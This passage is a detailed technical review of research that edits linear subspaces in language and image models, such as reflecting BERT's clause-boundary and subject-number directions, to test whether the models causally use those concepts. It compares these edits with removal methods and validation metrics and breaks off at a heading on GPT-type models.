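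*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) found partial transfer between constructions in a small model trained on about as many words as a child hears by age 12. The study used DAS to find directions for questions and for sentences such as "This robot, the student made", then measured on a logarithmic scale how far swapping values along each direction shifted the model's prediction. Directions scored 10.6 and 9.8 on the construction they came from, and 7.8 and 6.2 on the other one. Transfer was also weaker within a single construction when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, so partial transfer between BERT's clause types doesn't have to mean that each type has its own mechanism.

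A shared mechanism can also operate to different degrees. English speakers accept "I know what he looked down and saw" more readily than "I know what he hates art and loves", and Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) found in *Causal Drawbridges* that language models also treat the two differently. The models used the same filler-gap mechanism for both sentences as for ordinary questions, but blocked it to varying degrees. Something similar might explain BERT's smaller effects across clause types, though nobody appears to have tested this.

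Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, give a reason to be careful with the DAS results. Directions that DAS had learned in Pythia-1B worked poorly on sentences with new words and new templates. Activation patching, which copies the activity of one component from one sentence to another and involves no training, worked better. The same three attention heads mattered most in all seven filler-gap constructions, including relative clauses. Amplifying these heads also improved the model's subject–verb agreement, but only where a distracting noun in a relative clause or prepositional phrase came before the verb. The heads may therefore track sentence structure more generally, which again suggests a category wider than relative clauses.

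In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) answer part of this criticism. Across 15 languages and four models, they learned DAS directions for number agreement and for filler-gap questions in one language and applied them to others. The directions still worked when the correct continuations were words not used in training. DAS is therefore unlikely to have only memorised the output words, but the surrounding sentences still followed the same templates. The agreement sentences had prepositional phrases and the gaps were in questions, so the study doesn't test relative clauses directly.

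### Why BERT usually kept the right verb

Even after the positive counterfactual edit at layer 7, BERT still gave the correct verb about 78% of the total probability it assigned to "is" and "are". If BERT's verb predictions depended only on whether it encoded [MASK] as inside the clause, a successful edit should have reversed most of them in object relatives.

BERT probably has other ways to find the subject. By design, AlterRep does not change the nullspace part of the vector, which may already contain the subject's number by layer 7. The vectors of the other words also still encode the true boundary, and later layers can use them.

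*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) reports similar resistance in GPT-2. Four of the model's attention heads usually attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen forced all four to attend to a distracting noun instead, such as "bed" in "The flower by the bed is", and checked whether GPT-2 preferred a continuation that suits flowers ("blooming") or one that suits beds ("made"). The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, where 1 means that GPT-2 behaves as if the true subject were the only noun and 0 means that it behaves as if the distractor were. Redirecting four random heads had a significantly smaller effect on one of the paper's two measures but not on the other. Timkey and Linzen suggest, as one explanation for the resistance, that GPT-2 may also represent the subject elsewhere.

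When a model has no such alternatives, a small intervention can sharply reduce its accuracy. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a test of a two-layer model trained only on artificial agreement sentences without redundant cues. The model chose the right verb over 99% of the time, with up to three attractors. In three of four training runs, blocking a single attention link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50%. In the fourth, the model sent some of the information through its other layer, and accuracy collapsed only after the experimenters blocked both links.

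The 14-point rise is therefore a poor measure of how much BERT relies on clause boundaries. It could be too low because of redundancy, or too high because the coordinates were exaggerated fourfold.

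## Subject number in BERT

When Ravfogel and colleagues edited BERT's representation of the clause boundary, the model usually kept the right verb. Hao and Linzen instead applied their whole-subspace flip to grammatical number, and BERT usually switched to the wrong verb.

### The experiment

The sentences came from the 2021 study, so a relative clause always comes between the subject and the main verb. Hao and Linzen collected hidden vectors at the main subject, such as "author" in "The author that the teacher admires [MASK] happy". They used INLP to find eight directions that distinguish singular from plural subjects. They ran five trials, each with a new balanced sample of 4,000 vectors, and kept separate sentences for the test.

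Each edit reversed the eight coordinates at one layer and made them four times as large. The local edit changed only the subject's vector, and the global edit changed the vectors at every position. In "The author that the teachers admire [MASK] happy", the local edit should make BERT respond as if the sentence began "The authors that the teachers admire", which takes "are". If the same directions encode the number of every noun, the global edit should have the effect of "The authors that the teacher admires", which also takes "are".

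BERT's answer counted as correct if it gave the right form, "is" or "are", a higher probability than the wrong one.

### Reversal and erasure

Before any edit, BERT chose the correct verb in 91.7% of the sentences. Accuracy was 15.4% with the global edit at layer 8 and 57.5% with the local edit at the same layer.

Hao and Linzen treat accuracy near 0% as evidence that the edit reversed the subject's number, and accuracy near 50% as evidence only that the edit erased it. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, a model that has lost the subject's number will be right about half the time, even if it always predicts "is". To be wrong nearly every time, the model must still distinguish singular from plural subjects and predict the verb form that doesn't match, which random damage is very unlikely to cause.

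Reversing all of BERT's choices would give an accuracy of 8.3% rather than 0%, because its original errors would become correct answers. The global edit's accuracy of 15.4% is what we would get by reversing about 91% of the choices.

By the same arithmetic, the 57.5% could also result from reversing 41% of the choices and leaving the rest unchanged. The results for different kinds of sentence, described below, fit this explanation better than erasure.

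Erasure can also push accuracy well below 50% if every test sentence contains an attractor, a noun whose number differs from the subject's. A model that has lost the subject's number may make the verb agree with the attractor, which gives the wrong verb. Many of the 2021 test sentences have two nouns of the same number, so agreeing with the other noun gives the right verb. Erasure therefore could not bring the overall average accuracy close to zero.

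### How the encoding moves through the layers

The local edit's effect depended on whether another word also revealed the subject's number:

> The author that admires the teachers [MASK] happy.
>
> The author that the teachers admire [MASK] happy.

"Admires" agrees with "author", so BERT could infer from the verb alone that "author" is singular. Hao and Linzen call this a redundant cue. "Admire" agrees with "teachers", so it doesn't indicate whether "author" is singular or plural.

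Without a redundant cue, both edits brought accuracy close to zero at every layer from the embeddings to layer 6, so BERT's choice of verb depended entirely on the subject's own vector. Hao and Linzen conclude that this remains so until layer 9. With a redundant cue, editing the subject had no effect, and surprisingly, neither did editing the subject and the embedded verb together. Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT spreads the subject's number over several positions when the sentence gives more than one cue.

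Another possible explanation for the joint edit's failure is that it left the redundant cue, the verb's own number, intact. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used INLP to erase number from BERT's vectors and found that BERT relies on separate subspaces for nouns and verbs. Hao and Linzen learned their directions from subjects, which are nouns, so moving "admires" along those directions may not have changed its number. An edit that used noun directions on "author" and verb directions on "admires" would separate the two explanations, but Hao and Linzen don't report one.

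In layers 10 to 12, the subject's directions no longer worked at all, even in the global edit, which also changes [MASK]. Hao and Linzen then trained new probes on vectors from the main verb's position. Editing only the masked verb with these probes' directions brought accuracy close to zero. At layer 12, accuracy fell to 7.6%, about what a complete reversal would give.

The subject's vector still contains the subject's number in those layers. Lasri and colleagues found that linear probes could read number from nouns almost perfectly at every layer of BERT. By the top layers, though, BERT has already passed this information to the position where it uses it, so changing the copy at the subject makes no difference. This is another case where a probe finds information that the rest of the network no longer uses.

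Lasri and colleagues also found that information about number moved from the subject to the verb between layers 3 and 8, most of it through other words. That is earlier than in the sentences without a redundant cue, where the subject's vector mattered until layer 9. The difference may arise because Lasri and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia, which often contain other cues to the subject's number.

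### Other training runs and other words

A single trained network could have an unusual encoding by chance, so Hao and Linzen repeated the experiment on the MultiBERTs, 25 models with BERT-base's architecture trained from different random initial weights. The results were similar.

The paper concludes that the subspace encodes number selectively, because intervening on the number directions did not worsen perplexity on words other than nouns and verbs, while intervening on random directions raised it 52.8-fold.

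The 52.8-fold rise in perplexity also bears on the clause-boundary experiment, where random edits that enlarged coordinates by the same factor of four barely changed the choice between "is" and "are". In that experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues edited a single vector and compared the probabilities of only two words, whereas perplexity depends on how well BERT predicts the right word from its whole vocabulary. An edit could ruin BERT's predictions in general and still leave the balance between "is" and "are" much as it was. A stable probability of error is therefore poor evidence that an edit did no damage, and it would be worth measuring perplexity in such experiments too.

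All the test sentences follow templates. Hao and Linzen point out that in more natural text, BERT's choice of verb may also depend on meaning, common word combinations or the surrounding discourse.

### Why the effect exceeds that of clause boundaries

Hao and Linzen contrast their result with earlier studies, and put the largest effect in the 2021 paper at no more than 35 percentage points. The text of that paper doesn't contain this figure. The nearest numbers are:

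- a 14-point rise in the probability of error at layer 7
- a 16-point fall in sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb
- a switch to the right verb in up to 30% of those sentences

Perhaps 35 is a generous upper limit read from a graph. The two papers' main figures also measure different things. Hao and Linzen count how often there is a change in which verb BERT rates as more probable, while the 14 points are a change in average probability, which can rise a lot without changing which verb is more probable. But this difference can hardly explain the whole gap, because BERT still gave the right verb most of the probability after the clause edit.

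The most likely reason is that number determines the verb form directly. A clause boundary only helps identify the subject, and BERT still has to find that noun's number. If BERT can identify the subject in some other way, even a perfect edit of the boundary may not change the verb. In some relative clauses, both verbs agree with the same noun, so moving the boundary should make no difference. Neither study edited both concepts at the same positions in the same sentences, which would test this explanation.

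The number of edited positions could matter as well. Ravfogel and colleagues changed only [MASK], so the other words' vectors still encoded the true clause boundary. For subject number, Hao and Linzen found that editing every position at layer 8 lowered accuracy by 42 points more than editing just one, but one was enough at layer 12, where BERT had already gathered the information at [MASK]. Nobody seems to have tried editing every position for clause boundaries. Such an edit is harder to design because marking every word as inside the clause would leave the sentence with no boundary.

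A less obvious candidate is the position where the probes were trained. The failure in layers 10 to 12 shows that directions learned at one position may not work at another. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary words inside and outside relative clauses, then applied the directions to [MASK]. Lasri and colleagues analysed masked and visible verbs separately because the vectors of the two differ. Training the clause probes at masked positions would be an easy test and might strengthen the effect, especially in the upper layers.

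Differences in room for change explain little of the gap. A lack of room limited the negative counterfactual, but the positive one had about as much room as the number edit.

Hao and Linzen suggest another explanation for the small effects in earlier studies, that the linear encoding is a relatively small part of how the model represents the feature. That may be true of clause boundaries, but the existing experiments can't distinguish this explanation from the others. Hao and Linzen also acknowledge that a failed reversal never proves that a model doesn't use a linear encoding, because INLP may have missed it.

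### Reversing number in larger models

Most newer language models are decoder models like GPT, which see only the preceding words, so the last token's vector takes the place of [MASK]. The closest experiment on large decoder models, in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026), covers six models with up to 32 billion parameters. It reflected the last token's vector along a single axis, after subtracting the average vector so that the plane of reflection passed through the data's mean.

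Instead of training a probe, Schiffman searched for directions along which the hidden vectors vary a lot and along which moving them strongly changes the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. Since this search uses the model's output, some effect on the verb is unsurprising. But the resulting axis was also close to the difference between the average singular and average plural vectors (cosine similarity 0.92), which depends only on the hidden vectors and their labels.

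The 1,200 prompts all had an attractor, such as "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets". Each score in the table is the probability that a prompt with a plural subject favours plural verbs more strongly than a prompt with a singular subject does. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal.

| Model | Parameters | Layer edited | No edit | Axis removed | Axis reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
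| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Removing the axis brought the scores far below chance, probably because of the attractor rather than a reversal of the subject's number. Once the subject's number is gone, the attractor is the main remaining source of number information, and in these prompts it always favors the wrong verb. The drop from the removal score to the reflection score is therefore more informative than the drop from 0.5. In Gemma-2, for instance, reflection lowered the score only from 0.10 to 0.04.

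The score also compares prompts with each other, so it could reach 0 even if the model still preferred "is" in every prompt. In individual examples, the preferred verb can change too. After "The key next to the cabinets", reflection lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

Schiffman then edited the models as they generated longer texts, making the edit at each word just strong enough to reverse the preference among "is", "are", "was" and "were". GPT-2 Medium generated "all men is created equal". Other verbs changed as well, which is better evidence because the adjustment is designed to cause errors with those four. For example, Llama-3.1 generated text saying that artificial intelligence "have already made great strides".

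The best layer was near the end in every model, and in two of them it was the last. This agrees with BERT, where only the verb's position matters in the top layers. An edit this late shows that the verb form depends on this axis, but reveals little about how the model identifies the subject.

Boguraev and colleagues traced number through the layers of four multilingual decoder models by swapping a value along one learned direction between a singular and a plural sentence. The swap worked at early positions, such as the subject, in early layers, at positions in between in middle layers, and at the final position in late layers. This overall route is similar to the one in BERT.

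*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) identifies parts of Gemma 2B that probably carry out the last step. One attention head in layer 13 writes the subject's number along a single direction at the final position. A neuron in the same layer takes positive values for plural subjects and negative values for singular ones, and favours the matching verb form in each case. Adding or subtracting the direction, found in English sentences, reversed the model's choice of verb in Spanish.

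Khorasani and colleagues applied AlterRep itself to agreement tasks in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. On some tasks their probes for Pythia-70M were only about 70% accurate, and the edits became unstable. They judged the edits by whether other probes detected the new value. No one seems to have published a repeat of Hao and Linzen's experiment, which used INLP directions and measured verb accuracy, in a large decoder model.

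### Whether singular is the mirror image of plural

Reflection about zero assumes that singular and plural nouns have coordinates with opposite signs on the number direction. A model could instead mark plural nouns and leave singular ones unmarked, as English does by adding "-s" to most plural nouns. Suppose plural nouns have a coordinate of 4 and singular nouns have 0. Reversing the sign turns 4 into −4 but leaves 0 unchanged, so singular subjects stay singular. Reflecting about the midpoint, 2, swaps the two values.

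Hao and Linzen reverse signs without first subtracting an average. If BERT left singular subjects unmarked in this way, their edit could reverse only the plural ones, and accuracy would be near 50%. Accuracy at layer 12 is instead 7.6%, which suggests that singular and plural lie on opposite sides of zero there.

Some decoder models seem to leave the singular unmarked. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden vector into a small set of active features. In the word embeddings of three models, nearly all the features that influenced verb number were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones.

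They then set one feature on the subject to the value it has in the matching sentence where the subject has the opposite number, and measured the effect across 367 pairs of verb forms. The next table gives the results for the strongest feature in each model, in sentences with a relative clause. A value of 1 would mean the edit had the same effect as changing the noun itself.

| Model | Plural subject made singular | Singular subject made plural |
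|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 | 0.69 |

In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2b, removing the plural feature worked much better than adding it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had found a similar imbalance in the same Gemma model, where their English direction fully reversed the Spanish verb only for plural subjects. But Llama-3.1-8b shows the opposite pattern, so the imbalance isn't a general property of language models.

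Using a sparse autoencoder may also partly explain why there are few singular features. A sparse autoencoder mostly uses features with values of zero or more and adds a constant vector to every reconstruction, so it can represent a two-sided direction as a singular baseline plus a plural feature. That would not explain why adding the feature has less effect than removing it.

Hao and Linzen average over singular and plural subjects, which can hide a difference between the two when the reversal is incomplete. At layer 8, for example, accuracy is 15.4%, but without separate figures readers can't tell whether the edit failed equally often for both, or reversed almost every plural subject and missed about one in six singular ones.

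## Uses beyond English syntax

English grammar determines the right answer in an agreement experiment. If BERT encodes a singular subject as plural, it should predict "are" instead of "is". Other concepts allow only less specific predictions. Pushing a vector towards Spanish should make Spanish words more probable, but no rule determines which word is correct, and nobody knows in advance how a classifier should respond when a tweet becomes less detailed.

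### The language of a predicted word

mBERT and XLM-R each handle about 100 languages. Srinivasan and colleagues used AlterRep to test whether these models encode a word's language separately from its meaning. If they do, masking the last word of "I ate a cherry" and pushing its vector towards Spanish might yield "cereza", the Spanish word for cherry.

*Reflecting Hidden Representations Across Linear Probe Subspaces to Generate Counterfactuals* pairs English with each of Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Korean, and trains probes on 1,500 sentences per language to tell which of the two languages a token came from. In 205 to 243 test sentences per language, it then edits the masked word's vector in the last layer, with α = 3 and four INLP rounds, and compares the log probabilities of several words before and after the edit. The table shows how often each word's log probability changed as predicted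 when the edit pushed a sentence towards the other language.

| Word | Prediction | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word ("cherry") | falls | 98% | 99% |
| Random word in the original language | falls | 93% | 96% |
| Translation ("cereza") | rises | 98% | 92% |
| Random word in the new language | rises | 98% | 92% |

Random words, such as the Spanish for "pencil", were the control for meaning. Translations rose no more often than these words did, so Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the edit favours the new language in general rather than the translation specifically.

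An equal boost doesn't show that the meaning was lost, though, because an edit that changed the language and kept the meaning could also produce one. Suppose "cereza" starts with a probability of 0.001 and the word for pencil with 0.00001, and the edit multiplies both by 50. Their log probabilities rise by the same amount, and "cereza" is still 100 times as probable as the word for pencil.

The most likely next words are more informative. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example "One day while Cat was wandering about, he came to a …", for which the top completions were originally "friend", "house" and "dream". After the push towards Spanish, they were "coma", "car", "man", "la", "son", "del" and "más". Several of these are common Spanish words that don't fit the sentence, so the meaning seems to have been lost in this example.

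A second experiment used 16 rounds of INLP, probes trained on sentences that mixed two languages, and almost 28,000 fill-in-the-blank facts in English, Hindi and Korean. In XLM-R, the probability of the correct answer in the new language rose in 95% of cases and that of a random word in 86%, which hints at a small preference for the right meaning. In mBERT, both rose in 98% of cases.

Words from a third language were another control, because the edit should not have affected their probabilities. Those probabilities changed little when sentences were pushed towards the other language. But when Srinivasan and colleagues pushed sentences further towards the language they were already in, third-language words became less probable in 90% of cases in mBERT. The probes may therefore have captured something closer to "English or not English" than "English or Spanish". The same edit made the correct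 word more probable in only 54% of cases in mBERT and 36% in XLM-R, partly because that word was already very probable.

Editing the last layer also makes this a weaker test of use than the clause-boundary experiment. The only remaining step turns the vector into word scores, so a direction that separates English vectors from Spanish ones is almost certain to affect which language's words score highly. The result gives little evidence about whether earlier layers use language identity in their computations. Srinivasan and colleagues also don't report a comparison with random subspaces.

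More recent work on language subspaces uses removal, and it shows that findings can depend heavily on the outcome measure. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) edited Qwen2.5-7B while it solved school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They weakened the language component in the middle layers and strengthened it in the upper ones.

| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
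|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One direction, full strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The ten-direction edit produced the most correct answers of the three. But it made the model answer in the wrong language in almost a fifth of cases, and replacing the worked examples in the prompt with English ones improved accuracy by a similar amount without any edit. After Punglia and colleagues projected out the whole subspace, new probes could still identify the language over 99.7% of the time. Srinivasan and colleagues' four INLP rounds probably left a lot of language information behind too, and they acknowledge that some remained.

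### Affect and specificity in tweets

In *Counterfactual Probing for the Influence of Affect and Specificity on Intergroup Bias* (2023), Govindarajan, Mahowald and colleagues applied AlterRep to a classifier instead of a word predictor. Their data were tweets in which one member of the US Congress mentions another. A tweet counts as in-group if both members belong to the same party. They fine-tuned BERTweet, a BERT-type model trained on 850 million English tweets, to tell in-group from out-group tweets with the mentioned name hidden.

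They wanted to know whether the classifier uses affect (whether the writer feels warmly towards the other person or approves of their actions) and specificity (how much detail the tweet gives). They adapted their prediction from a theory in social psychology that people describe the good behaviour of their own group and the bad behaviour of others in more abstract terms. The two concepts should therefore interact, with positive affect pointing to the in-group in a vague tweet and to the out-group in a detailed one.

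They trained the probes on three random tokens per tweet and edited layer 11 with α = 4. They edited a random 30% of each tweet's tokens so that the number of edits scaled with tweet length. As a control, they replaced the probe directions with random ones. They tracked how the share of the 325 test tweets that the model classed as in-group changed as the number of INLP rounds grew.

After 32 rounds of INLP, pushing towards positive affect made the classifier label almost all the tweets as in-group, and pushing towards negative affect had the opposite effect, though more slowly. The results for specificity were inconclusive. Pushing towards high specificity had no more effect than the random control, while pushing towards low specificity made the classifier label every tweet as in-group after 48 rounds. Neither concept's effect depended on the other, contrary to the prediction.

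Leakage may partly explain the affect result. In-group tweets tend to be more positive (correlation 0.2), and layer 11 of this classifier presumably encodes the in-group/out-group distinction strongly, because the model was fine-tuned to make it. An affect probe could therefore pick up part of that distinction, and pushing along the probe's direction would then change the classifier's answer directly. Leakage could also explain the odd result for low specificity, since in-group tweets were slightly less specific in those probes' training data (correlation −0.13). Training the affect probes separately on in-group and out-group tweets would test this, much as the INLP paper trained its gender probes within one profession at a time.

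Damage to the model is another concern. Govindarajan and colleagues attribute erratic results beyond 40 rounds to the language model breaking down, and the low-specificity effect appeared after that point. Fine-tuning had already impaired BERTweet's ability to predict words before any edit. In a tweet beginning "Happy …", the original model's top completions were "birthday" and "anniversary", while the fine-tuned model predicted "sworn". After the edit towards negative affect, it predicted "killing" and "opposition". These words have negative connotations, so the edit seems to have changed affect, but they make no sense in the tweet.

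### Oblique reflection in image models

An image encoder such as CLIP turns a picture into a single vector. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) edit that vector and then use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn it into a counterfactual picture. A second code preserves details of the original, such as its background.

Their first kind of edit flips the sign of the vector's coordinate along one direction, such as one for hair colour, rather than setting it to a chosen sign. This is an ordinary reflection with m = 1.

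The second kind tests a particular classifier, which they approximate with a linear probe. One of their classifiers was supposed to detect blond hair, but in 98% of its training pictures hair colour went together with gender. Reflecting along the probe's own weights w would change hair colour, gender and make-up all at once, because the classifier relies on all of them. Bender and Morik instead move the vector h along a direction v that stands for just one feature, far enough to reverse the probe's score. If t is the distance to move, then

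w · (h + tv) = −(w · h)

Expanding the left side gives w · h + t(w · v), so t = −2(w · h) / (w · v), and the new vector is

h − 2 ((w · h) / (w · v)) v

This is an oblique reflection. Like an ordinary reflection, it leaves vectors on the boundary unchanged, and applying it twice restores the original vector. When v equals w, it is the ordinary reflection.

It doesn't preserve length, however. For the same h = (3, −1, 2), with w = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), we get w · v = 0.6 and t = −10, so the result is (−3, −9, 2). The score changes from 3 to −3, as in an ordinary reflection, but the vector moves by 10 instead of 6, and its length grows from 3.7 to 9.7. The closer the angle between v and w is to 90 degrees, the further the vector has to move. At 80 degrees it moves almost six times as far as in an ordinary reflection, and at 90 degrees no movement along v can change the score.

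Moving the vector far enough in almost any direction will reverse the probe's score, so a reversed score is not evidence that the classifier relies on the feature. The distance the vector moves and the classifier's response to the finished picture are more informative.

Oblique reflection also works on the earlier example with y and n, where ordinary reflection failed along both directions. If w is the best probe's direction, (1, −1), and v is the direction between the class averages, (1, 0), it turns (0.2, −0.8) into (−1.8, −0.8), the same result as repeating LEACE's step. AlterRep uses each probe's weights both to measure the concept and to change it, but these are separate tasks. Measuring with the probe and moving along the difference between class averages might also cause less leakage in language models.

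### Projection against counterfactual pictures

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) gave up reflection in a follow-up, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They argue that multiplying a coordinate by any fixed number has too weak an effect on some pictures and too strong an effect on others. They instead move the coordinate to the smallest or largest value it takes in a set of real pictures. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, also departs from reflection in one respect, by favouring counterfactuals that shift vectors by a translation, on the grounds that many concepts in language models take this form.

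Bender and colleagues then used the pictures to repair classifiers. When an edit changed only an irrelevant feature, such as gender, but the classifier changed its answer, they added the edited picture to the training data with its original label and retrained. The alternative repair projected the irrelevant direction out of the encoder's vectors and retrained a linear classifier on the result. The table shows how much of the gap to perfect accuracy each repair closed, with all combinations of class and irrelevant feature weighted equally. In Square, an artificial dataset, the classifier should judge the brightness of a small square and ignore the background.

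| Repair | Square | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 53.4% | 22.6% |
| Training on counterfactual pictures | 84.7% | 70.6% |

Their explanation is that the encoder represents a feature along many directions, so a retrained classifier can still find it after one is removed. Passing a counterfactual picture back through the encoder changes the representation along all of those directions together. The explanation fits experience with INLP, where one round is rarely enough. But the comparison comes from a single run and doesn't include a stronger removal method, such as LEACE or several rounds of INLP.

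The edits were no longer reflections, so this also isn't a comparison of removal with reflection. In Bender and Morik's earlier paper, which did use oblique reflection, the advantage was smaller. Projection raised average accuracy on blond hair from 55.0% to 66.8%, and training on counterfactuals raised it to 72.3%.

The most useful idea here for other reflection experiments is a check that Bender and colleagues call a verified flip. A flip is verified if the real classifier changes its answer on the finished picture and re-encoding that picture shows that the intended coordinate moved the right way. They tried this on a classifier for fireboats and lifeboats, deliberately trained to rely on water jets. Moving along the water-jet direction flipped the linear probe 444 times and the real classifier 109 times, and 92 of those 109 flips also met the encoder condition. Another direction flipped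 the probe 309 times, but only 4 of its flips met both conditions.

Turning an altered vector back into a picture shows that some input has roughly the intended properties. The AlterRep experiments on BERT, mBERT, XLM-R and BERTweet had no such check, because the experimenters did not turn the altered vectors back into sentences. Even with this check, the picture may differ from the original in other ways. For example, some edits meant to change the railway tracks in a photograph redrew the whole scene.

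### What counts as success

A negative result is hard to interpret without a rule like subject-verb agreement. BERT nearly always chose the right verb in the attractor sentences before any edit, so it distinguishes the cases that the edit should affect. There is no comparable evidence that BERTweet's classifier should respond to specificity. If an edit has no effect, the classifier may not use specificity, the probes may have missed it, or the psychological theory may not apply to politicians' tweets.

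Positive results are also less specific than those for agreement, where an edit should matter only in sentences with an attractor. For language, the prediction is only that thousands of words will become more probable, and for affect, that one of two labels will become more common. A direction that leaks the label can produce the affect result in every tweet.

Pham and Nguyen also tested their reflection-based rotation on questions about social bias, ethics and toxic language. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved from 61.6% to 73.2% on the bias questions, and Llama-2-7B-Chat improved from 21.7% to 60.9% on the ethics questions. All the ethics scores are multiples of 1/23, so that test probably had only 23 questions. These gains show that the edits helped the models choose the preferred answers, but not that the models normally use the direction the probe found.

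## Testing whether only the intended concept changes

An edit that changes the verb BERT predicts may have changed more than the concept under study. Hao and Linzen used perplexity to test for general damage. Canby and colleagues test more narrowly whether the edited vector encodes the new value of the target concept and whether it still encodes the old value of another concept. They use validation probes, which are classifiers that play no part in the edit.

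### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues train the validation probes on different sentences from those used to train the editing probes, and in these sentences the two concepts are statistically independent. If the concepts were correlated, a validation probe for subject number might partly respond to the number of a nearby noun, and would then indicate a change in the subject when only the noun had changed. The researchers leave such correlations in the editing probes' training data because experimenters often can't remove them in practice.

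A validation probe gives a probability for each value of a concept. Suppose an edit should turn a singular subject into a plural one, and afterwards the probe gives 0.9 to plural and 0.1 to singular. Ideally, these would be 1 and 0. The total variation distance between the actual and ideal probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences, (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. Completeness is 1 minus this distance, or 0.9.

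Selectivity compares the probabilities for the other concept before and after the edit. Suppose a second probe gives a nearby noun probabilities of 0.8 for singular and 0.2 for plural before the edit, and 0.6 and 0.4 after it. The distance between the two distributions is 0.2. The largest possible distance is 0.8, which would occur if the probe gave plural a probability of 1 after the edit, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.75.

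Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75) ≈ 0.82

The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1, but if its completeness is 0.02, its reliability is only 0.04, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.51.

Removal has a different ideal result, because a vector without the concept should encode neither value. Canby and colleagues therefore use equal probabilities as the ideal. For a two-valued concept, they double the distance between the probe's probabilities and equal probabilities, then subtract the result from 1 to get completeness, so a probe that is still certain gives a completeness of 0. If the probe gives 0.7 and 0.3 after removal, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

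This makes a high score harder to reach for removal than for reflection, because removal has to leave the vector right at the validation probe's boundary, while reflection can overshoot it by any amount without losing completeness. Canby and colleagues defend equal probabilities as the target for removal because neither the model nor the validation probe was trained on edited vectors, so neither could have learned to fall back on the more common value. That seems right, but the probe may still give unequal probabilities. If removal deletes everything a linear probe responds to, the probe's score is its intercept, which need not be close to zero.

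### Subject number and a nearby noun

The test sentences come from the Wikipedia collection that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg made for their study of attractors. In "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the model should give "locks" a higher probability than "lock". The target concept is the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The concept to preserve is the number of "keys", the noun just before the gap, which does not affect the verb in English.

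About 83% of the 305,000 test sentences have no such noun, so selectivity depends on the remaining 50,000 or so. In those, the nearby noun is singular about 86% of the time after a singular subject and about 70% of the time after a plural one. The editing probes can pick up this mild correlation.

Researchers first developed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the rival methods, to fool image classifiers. It uses a small neural network as the probe. For each number in the hidden vector, FGSM computes whether increasing or decreasing it would raise the probability the probe assigns to the new value, then moves the number by a small fixed amount in that direction. The best amount for BERT was 0.112, which moves the 768-number vector a distance of about 3.1.

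A preprint version of February 2025 gives these scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting (for AlterRep, the α of 0.1 discussed earlier):

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The selectivity scores are worse than they look, because an edit can score 0.5 even when it completely erases the nearby noun's number, taking the probe from certain that the noun is singular to evenly split. FGSM's 0.40 therefore means it often pushed the noun towards the opposite number. AlterRep's 0.72 could mean it reversed the noun's number in about 28% of sentences, or weakened the encoding somewhat in all of them.

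It would also help to know whether the noun became singular or plural, which the score doesn't show. If it tended to become plural when the edit made the subject plural, the subspace isn't specific to the subject's number, and the change to the noun could contribute to the change of verb. If it changed in either direction equally often, the cause is more likely to be general damage.

More complete edits also changed BERT's behaviour more. Before any edit, BERT chose the right verb in 98.6% of the sentences. Reflection and the gradient methods could reduce that accuracy to nearly zero, while the two removal methods reduced it less.

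However, AlterRep did best only in BERT's last three layers, and the gradient methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9. Ravfogel and colleagues found their clause-boundary effects in layers 5 to 8, so the score of 0.83 is for a different layer and a different concept from their main result.

### Results in GPT-type models

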